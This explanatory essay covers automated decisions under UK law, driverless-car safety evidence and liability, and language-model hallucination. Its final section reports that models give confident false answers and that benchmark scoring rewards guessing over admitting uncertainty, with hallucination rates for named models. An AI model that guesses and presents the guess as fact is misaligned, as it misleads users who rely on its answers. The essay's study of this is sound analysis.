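British law now gives people fewer specific rights when a human takes a real part in an automated decision. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law has covered significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. The person affected has the right to be given information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if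 software strongly influenced the outcome.

Suppose a council uses software to score applications for emergency housing, and Amir's application fails. He has all four rights if the software alone rejects him, but none of them under Article 22C if an officer reads his file, sees the low score and agrees with it. The council is still legally responsible for the decision. But if its officers behave like the participants in the hiring experiment, their decisions could match the software's almost exactly.

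An officer who signs without reading the file is presumably not meaningfully involved, but Amir would find this hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that, in European Union law, a court can't show that automation bias swayed a reviewer without knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In discrimination cases, courts judge this more by context and intuition than by statistics. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* reports that councils increasingly name an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. Amir could then ask that officer about the decision, but he still wouldn't know how carefully the officer had checked it.

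Huq would fill the gap with a duty that British courts established in the 1970s, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep them, which left very little time to select pupils. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education secretary ordered the council to go back to the original plan. In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question, which was whether the council was acting unreasonably, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He had not taken those steps, because he never established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

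Huq argues that when software materially influences a decision, an official has to inquire into the software as well as the applicant. The official needs reasonable grounds to think the system is reliable and suits the task, and the more the authority relies on the system, the more it needs to know about it. Amir's council might have to find out what the score predicts, whose records the software learned from and how often it is wrong about people in his situation. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council which cannot explain where its key inputs came from may struggle to defend its decision.

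This duty fits the evidence better than requiring another reviewer, because an authority can ask its supplier once what a score predicts and apply the answer to every case.

But the duty is weaker than it sounds. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the court held that the authority decides how far to inquire, and that judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because an authority that relies heavily on a system cannot decide rationally without information about the system's reliability.

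That may be optimistic, because a council could reply that its supplier had tested the software on millions of records, and a court might accept this without asking whether those records measured the right thing. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, said in a lecture that judicial review is not yet adequately suited to some aspects of scrutinising AI.

Amir would also have to know that software was involved before he could argue that the council had failed to inquire into it. Article 22C would have given him a right to information about the decision, but he lost that right when the officer took part. Huq's proposal would therefore protect more people if authorities also had to tell applicants whenever a score had influenced the result.

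## Driverless cars: billions of miles of data and three ways of assigning blame

In most cars that can steer themselves, a person in the driver's seat has to catch the software's mistakes, often within a second or two. Tesla sells such a system to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Both companies cite the distance their cars have covered as a reason to trust them. Tesla's total is far larger, but very few of its miles show whether the car is safe without a person supervising it.

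### Training miles and validation miles

Engineers can use a mile of driving to train software, for example by showing it how a person steered around a fallen branch, or to validate it, by testing whether the finished software drives safely. The organisers of the Dutch birth competition separated these uses by keeping a million people's records out of training. With cars, it also matters who was driving. Software can learn from miles that a person drove or supervised, but engineers need miles it drove alone to test whether it still needs that person.

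Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how many validation miles would be enough. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

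e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the least demanding version of the test. If one person dies along the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before selling them by test-driving alone. Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016, but the same calculation still applies.

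The test takes fewer miles for more common events. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so the same test would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. But injuries are only a proxy for deaths, since a fleet could avoid most minor collisions and still kill people as often as human drivers do.

### Tesla's case for volume

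Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued for a decade that learning from a huge fleet of cars will make self-driving safe. His *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016) promised self-driving ten times safer than manual driving "via massive fleet learning". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes his more specific claim, from January 2026, that "Roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving, because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity". He meant that drivers meet a great many situations that are each rare. If one arises once in 100 million miles, 10 billion miles will contain about a hundred examples of it.

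This is a good argument for training on a lot of data. It also meets the condition that Halevy and colleagues set, because human drivers constantly produce records of good driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence prepared for European approval, says the company's software learns to imitate high-quality human driving. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical, accepts that no competitor can match Tesla's fleet.

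The threshold is harder to defend. In 2016 Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles before approving self-driving, which sounds like a validation figure, though his next sentence gave the rate of "fleet learning". By 2026 the figure was 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla passed it that spring, when its customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD on. In October the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving in customers' cars would come in the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that owners would at first have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, which covers small parts of six metropolitan areas. Musk had offered only a rough estimate, and the software has improved, but passing 10 billion miles did not show that the cars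 could drive alone.

### What supervised miles measure

Tesla says that cars using FSD travel 5.3 million miles per major collision, eight times as far as the average American driver's 660,000. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that the FSD figure is based on 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, so its random error is only about 7% either way.

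The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to the comparison itself. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, also lists several ways in which Tesla may undercount its own crashes:

- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
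- The figure for human drivers includes crashes after which a car needed towing but no airbag had gone off. Tesla leaves such crashes out of its own figure.
- A very severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

A fairer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with automatic emergency braking and similar features switched on. In Tesla's European evidence, the rate of major collisions is 40–69% lower with FSD than in these cars, depending on the type of road. FSD therefore goes 1.7 to 3.2 times as far per major collision, a much smaller advantage than eight times.

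Carscoops raises another common objection, that people use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. This is true but explains only a small part of the difference. In November 2025 Tesla put the average driver's rate at one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. About 37% of FSD's miles were in cities. An average driver with the same mix would have a major collision about every 870,000 miles, compared with every 5.3 million for FSD, which is about six times as far.

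Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so when driving is easy. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that selection effects are possible. Billions more miles recorded in the same way would not remove this bias.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and its supervisor together. If s is the rate at which the software alone would crash, and c is the share of those crashes that the driver prevents, then

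recorded crash rate = s × (1 − c).

Suppose that the software alone would crash every 50,000 miles and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. The company would record one crash per 5 million miles. It would record the same rate if the software alone would crash every 4 million miles and drivers prevented only 20% of those crashes. Only the second car might be ready to drive alone. Tesla says that the driver's ability to take over contributes to its results.

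Tesla's record of unsupervised driving comes from its robotaxis and is short. Compton (2026) reports the company's July claim in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the human crash rate in Waymo's cities, a driver would have about a one in four chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so the result is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" includes every injury. By October the total was nearly 2 million miles. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles on 2 December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

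Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over roughly 800,000 miles to February 2026. Electrek estimates that this is about four times the human rate in similar conditions, though such comparisons are rough because people often do not report minor bumps. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight more crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel.

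Outsiders have trouble checking Tesla's safety record. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found a record 236 crashes in July 2026 involving FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system. Four were fatal, and the public had not known that either system was involved. The software did not necessarily get worse, because daily FSD mileage had doubled between January and late April alone. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe how redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. Koopman says that no other company redacts as much.

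### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about a thirty-seventh of Tesla's 10 billion miles, but no driver was there to correct the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, which Fortune published in November 2026, gives the main result, 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes and publishes figures for more severe outcomes on its safety website. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

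| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,030 | about 185 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Waymo starts with the crashes it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and counts them all, regardless of fault. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where its cars operate. The estimate accounts for where in each city the cars drive, since some districts are more dangerous than others.

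Random error is small for injury crashes, the most common outcome. With about 185 of them, the reduction would be between 79% and 85% if the estimate for human drivers were exact. The range for serious-injury crashes would be wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only three.

The human estimate is less certain. Many minor crashes never reach police records, so an analyst has to estimate how many there were. Road type also matters, because people crash less often per mile on freeways than on surface streets. An earlier version of Waymo's website used human rates for surface streets, which would be too high for judging freeway rides. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calls the results promising but says they depend on the method. Still, Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the estimate of human injury crashes were more than five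 times too high, and nothing suggests an error of that size.

A company that studies its own product can also choose which outcomes to show. Waymo (2025) narrowed its website to the three outcomes in the table, on the grounds that they measure safety directly. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The smaller reduction may be partly due to a different measure. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical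 and notes that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

When Waymo had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of its most serious recent crashes and found few that were clearly Waymo's fault. The clearest case involved a wheel that came off. Waymo estimated at the time that it had 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. It has since driven nearly three times as far, and the estimate has risen only to 82%.

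It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo's total is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's three categories do not list deaths separately. At the national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles of human driving. Even a much safer fleet would have to drive several times that distance to show a large reduction in deaths.

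### The freeway closure of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year and said that no collisions or injuries had resulted. The company kept its taxis running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

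Because nobody was hurt, these incidents would not change the 82% figure, though they would matter a great deal to a road crew behind the barriers. California judged the cars by whether they stay off closed roads, which the injury count does not include.

It also matters that several cars made the mistake, because cars running the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the same situation arises. Human drivers differ, so one person's misreading of a barrier is little evidence that the next driver will misread it. The calculations above treat crashes as independent, so they are too optimistic about rare situations in which many cars can make the same mistake.

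Driving more ordinary miles is a slow way to test for this. If a confusing closure came up once in 10 million miles, 271 million miles would include only about 27 of them. Engineers could instead stage a hundred closures on a test track in a few weeks. Kalra and Paddock likewise called for new ways of demonstrating safety. Tesla has run more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. But these tests used predefined features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, so they may not show how a car would handle a situation nobody thought to include.

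### The safety driver in Tempe

When such a system hurts someone, the person closest to the controls is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this with the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The idea can apply even to an operator who is partly at fault, provided they take more of the blame than their control over events would justify.

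On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 43 miles an hour, the car was then some 110 metres away, more than twice the distance a car normally needs to stop. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.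 Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had made other choices that left Vasquez as the last protection. It had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to reduce false alarms, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Managers could review video of their safety drivers but rarely did. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but they also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of safety drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

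Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome well. Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But she had not designed the delay or disabled the brakes, and Uber had good reason to expect lapses of attention, given earlier experiments on human monitoring. The idea fits the investigators' report less well, because they described the company's part in detail. But the report had few direct consequences for Uber, since the board can recommend changes but can't punish anyone.

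Uber's engineers did not need more data to know that people cross roads in unexpected places, although more test miles might eventually have shown it.

### The shared verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), describes a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

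In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault. It held the company liable for about $43 million, its share of the compensation, and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in the case, which was before a federal appeals court. They asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as they say Florida law requires. The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to $172 million. They argue that very large awards discourage innovation that benefits society. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can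 reintroduce it.

The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but not all of it, so the crumple zone failed to protect Tesla here. The company still describes its product in a way that relies on one. Its European evidence states that "the driver retains ultimate responsibility" and credits the driver's interventions when explaining the system's low collision rate. Tesla's safety record therefore improves when an attentive driver prevents a crash, but the company holds inattentive drivers responsible for the crashes they fail to prevent.

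The plaintiffs also needed evidence under Tesla's control. Koopman says Tesla claimed not to have a severe-crash report that the car had sent it. Without such records, a jury must rely mostly on the driver's own account, which makes it easier to blame the driver.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Waymo takes legal responsibility for its cars' driving, as Electrek notes, but Tesla does not for FSD in customers' cars. With no driver on board, the company is the obvious party to hold responsible. State laws reflect this differently. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. Florida treats the system itself as the operator, which makes it clearer whether there was a violation than who must pay for it. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies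 must also carry $5 million in insurance or equivalent security to test or deploy such cars there.

These rules mostly concern traffic violations and permits, so an injured person may still have to prove in court that the company was at fault. But regulators can quickly restrict a company's permission to operate, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Arizona did something similar in 2018, when it suspended Uber's permission to test there eight days after Herzberg's death.

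Tesla runs some of its taxis in Texas with nobody at the controls, but every one of its Bay Area taxis has a safety driver. Lambert explains that California requires the drivers because Tesla does not want to give the state the data that a more automated service would have to provide. As a result, Tesla will be able to blame a human driver if one of its taxis hits someone in San Francisco.

Removing the driver may also shift blame for the software's mistakes to a remote operator outside the car. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post highly critical of Tesla, points to five interventions by remote operators in recent federal crash data. A remote operator sees the road through cameras and may get involved only after the software is in trouble. If that person steers a car into a cyclist, investigators will need to know what the operator could see,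 how long they had to react, and who decided how many cars one person should watch.

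## Large AI models that answer when they do not know

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in 2009 for the value of sheer volume of data, and their argument has had its greatest success with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers have trained successive generations on more text with more computing power, and the models have become far more capable. They still state falsehoods with confidence, partly because some facts are missing from any collection of text, however large, and partly because developers have rewarded models for guessing.

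### What more data and computing have bought

The gains are clearest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new model scored 98% little more than a year later. That model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

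Models also recall more facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, no model got more than 39% of the questions right. On the December 2026 leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79%, even though the firm had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy. More data is only part of the explanation, since OpenAI also credits years of research and improvements to later stages of training.

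Proofs suit these models because people can check the answers. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 44 attempts have a 99% chance of including a correct proof. A program that checks proofs line by line can discard the wrong ones, so they waste only computing time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a refund or a court case usually gets one answer and has no program to check it.

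### Why true training data can still produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to give high probabilities to text like its training data. This produces a base model, which developers later adjust in post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make some kinds of false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true.

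Their proof links generating statements to classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the true training text and half are random but plausible errors. A base model can serve as the classifier: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × (share of test statements classified wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ.

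The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cutoff and the share of the model's output that does. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

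The inequality holds because both kinds of classification mistake lead to false output. A false statement above the cutoff has a sizeable probability, so the model will sometimes generate it. If some true text falls below the cutoff, a calibrated model must put an equal share of its output there. True statements below the cutoff can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so nearly all of it is false.

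### A worked example with birthdays

No classifier can recognise the right date for a person whose birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and they show that a simple count predicts how many errors to expect. Let N be the number of birthday statements in the training data, and let s be the share of them about people whose birthday appears exactly once. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

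error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. Then s is 20%, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model (δ = 0) would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20%, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

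Facts seen once matter, even though the model could have memorised them, because their share of the training data estimates how often the model will encounter someone it has never seen. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection has ten birthday statements: four about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie and one each about two strangers. Two of the ten are about people who appear once, so roughly one in five further statements from the same source would be about somebody new. A calibrated model also produces statements about new people about a fifth of the time, and each date it gives for them has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

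A larger collection helps the model with the people it adds, but not with anyone still missing. Many of the added people will also appear only once, so s may fall slowly.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each fact is random and independent of the others. A model can infer some real facts from context, such as a person's likely native language.
- The training data contain no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these conditions fail.
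- People ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text does.
- The model is calibrated. Post-training can change that, so the bound does not apply to finished chatbots.

The last assumption matters most because it means hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of ordinary text, but a customer service system doesn't need to model ordinary text well.

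A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out a further limit. The earlier framework that this theorem extends defines a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model trained on documents that repeat a myth would make no error in repeating it. Similarity to past text is a proxy for truth, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the hospital risk score.

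Some errors have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters harder. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out step by step and correctly found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, a better method fixed this error without more data.

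### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers use post-training partly to reduce hallucinations, but they also want their models to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points.

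Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the other 40 blank, and the second guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time. The second model gets about 64 right and ranks higher, although it gives about 36 false answers. If graders subtracted a point for each false answer, the first model would score 60 and the second about 28.

With a penalty of k points for an error, an answer with probability c of being right is worth c − k(1 − c) on average, which is positive only if

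c > k/(1 + k).

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer, and deducts one point for a wrong answer, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. A nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want every benchmark to state its threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its answers to the rule. Some school examinations have long used similar penalties.

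Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They therefore doubt that adding more specialised tests for hallucination will help while the main ones reward guessing. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

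The paper proves which strategy is best under a scoring rule, but it does not train models under both rules to measure how much scoring matters in practice. The best evidence on that comes from the large differences between current models.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers/(wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

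The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. The GPT-6.2 Astra rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the figures for the other three models come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

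| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–79 | 12–21 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65 | about 17 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | about 5 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | about 2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The 65 right answers for Opus 5.5 come from its rate and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones). The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is wide because the November article gives its accuracy only as a rank, second behind Claude Fable 5.2.

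The hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not get right, rather than of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes Carbon as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", but if Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, it would have hallucinated on about 2% of all questions. Likewise, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not mean that most of its answers are false. The test also measures what a model can recall, so it gives little idea of how often a model would be wrong if it could look up the answer.

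The hallucination rate also does not show how confident the model was, or how confident it should have been. A model might be certain of 64 answers out of 100, 70% sure of another 30 and ignorant about the other six. If it answers the first 94 and declines the rest, it gets 85 right and nine wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 60%, because it answered nine of the 15 questions it did not get right. Yet with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, all 94 answers were worth giving. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, 67, although its 79% accuracy implies that it gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

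A user who will check the answer may want the model to guess. A doctor looking up a dose probably does not.

### Why the differences point to developers' choices

Models that know more do not always guess less, which suggests that gaps in the training data are not the only cause of guessing. Argon knows less than the other three models in the table and guesses least. The November 2025 results showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while the much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49.

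The rate can also vary with the settings of a single model. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and a customer can switch between the two without any new training data.

Google's earlier model Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% at launch, and Artificial Analysis listed its accuracy in March 2026 as 56% on the older version of the test. Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, and its accuracy is 48% on the newer, harder version. Google has not shown which change in training caused the drop in hallucination rate, but much greater knowledge is unlikely to be the reason Argon guesses less.

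Scoring may have encouraged the change. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer and counts towards Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking. This scoring is close to the remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to lower hallucination, though this doesn't prove that Google trained the model with the ranking in mind.

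Data still matter. Developers can train a model to decline a question about an obscure birthday, but the model needs a source that contains the date to answer reliably.

### What happened when researchers enlarged an image collection

Real training data also contain errors, insults and prejudice, which Kalai and colleagues leave out of their theorem. Birhane and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers collect more such data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises their experiment, which compared models trained on two public collections of captioned web images, one with about 400 million images and the other with about 2 billion.

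The models were CLIP models, which score how well an image matches each of several written labels. An early version of the experiment, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), gave one such model photographs of faces and labels including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The scores for each face add up to 1, so the model could not reject every label. With the larger collection, the average score for "human being" fell from 0.186 to 0.094. The average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women.

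In the 2024 study of 14 models, the effect of more data depended on model size. Training on the larger collection raised the probability of labelling Black men as criminals by 65% and Latino men by 69% in some large models, but lowered those probabilities in some smaller ones. Larger models may pick up more of the associations in their data, including harmful ones, but a comparison of 14 models can't establish that.

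The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Earlier work by Birhane and colleagues found that hateful content was more common in the larger collection, so the two collections differed in content as well as size. A developer who added 1.6 billion carefully chosen images might get a different result. But developers often enlarge a dataset by taking more material from the web, and in this experiment the good material did not offset the bad.

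*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes another comparison of the two collections, in which the larger one doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their race skew. The paper labels the people throughout the smaller collection so that researchers can trace a model's biases to particular images. Such labels could show developers what to remove before they add more data.

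### Who answered for false output

In the best-known legal case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But it linked to a page that said they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and got no refund.

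In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

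The airline also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a website more reliable than another. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling does not settle whether a company could use a contract to shift the risk to its customers.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been a language model, or it may have followed a script that an employee wrote wrongly, so the case may not involve hallucination, though people often cite it as an example. Rivers did not need to know which it was, because it was enough to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

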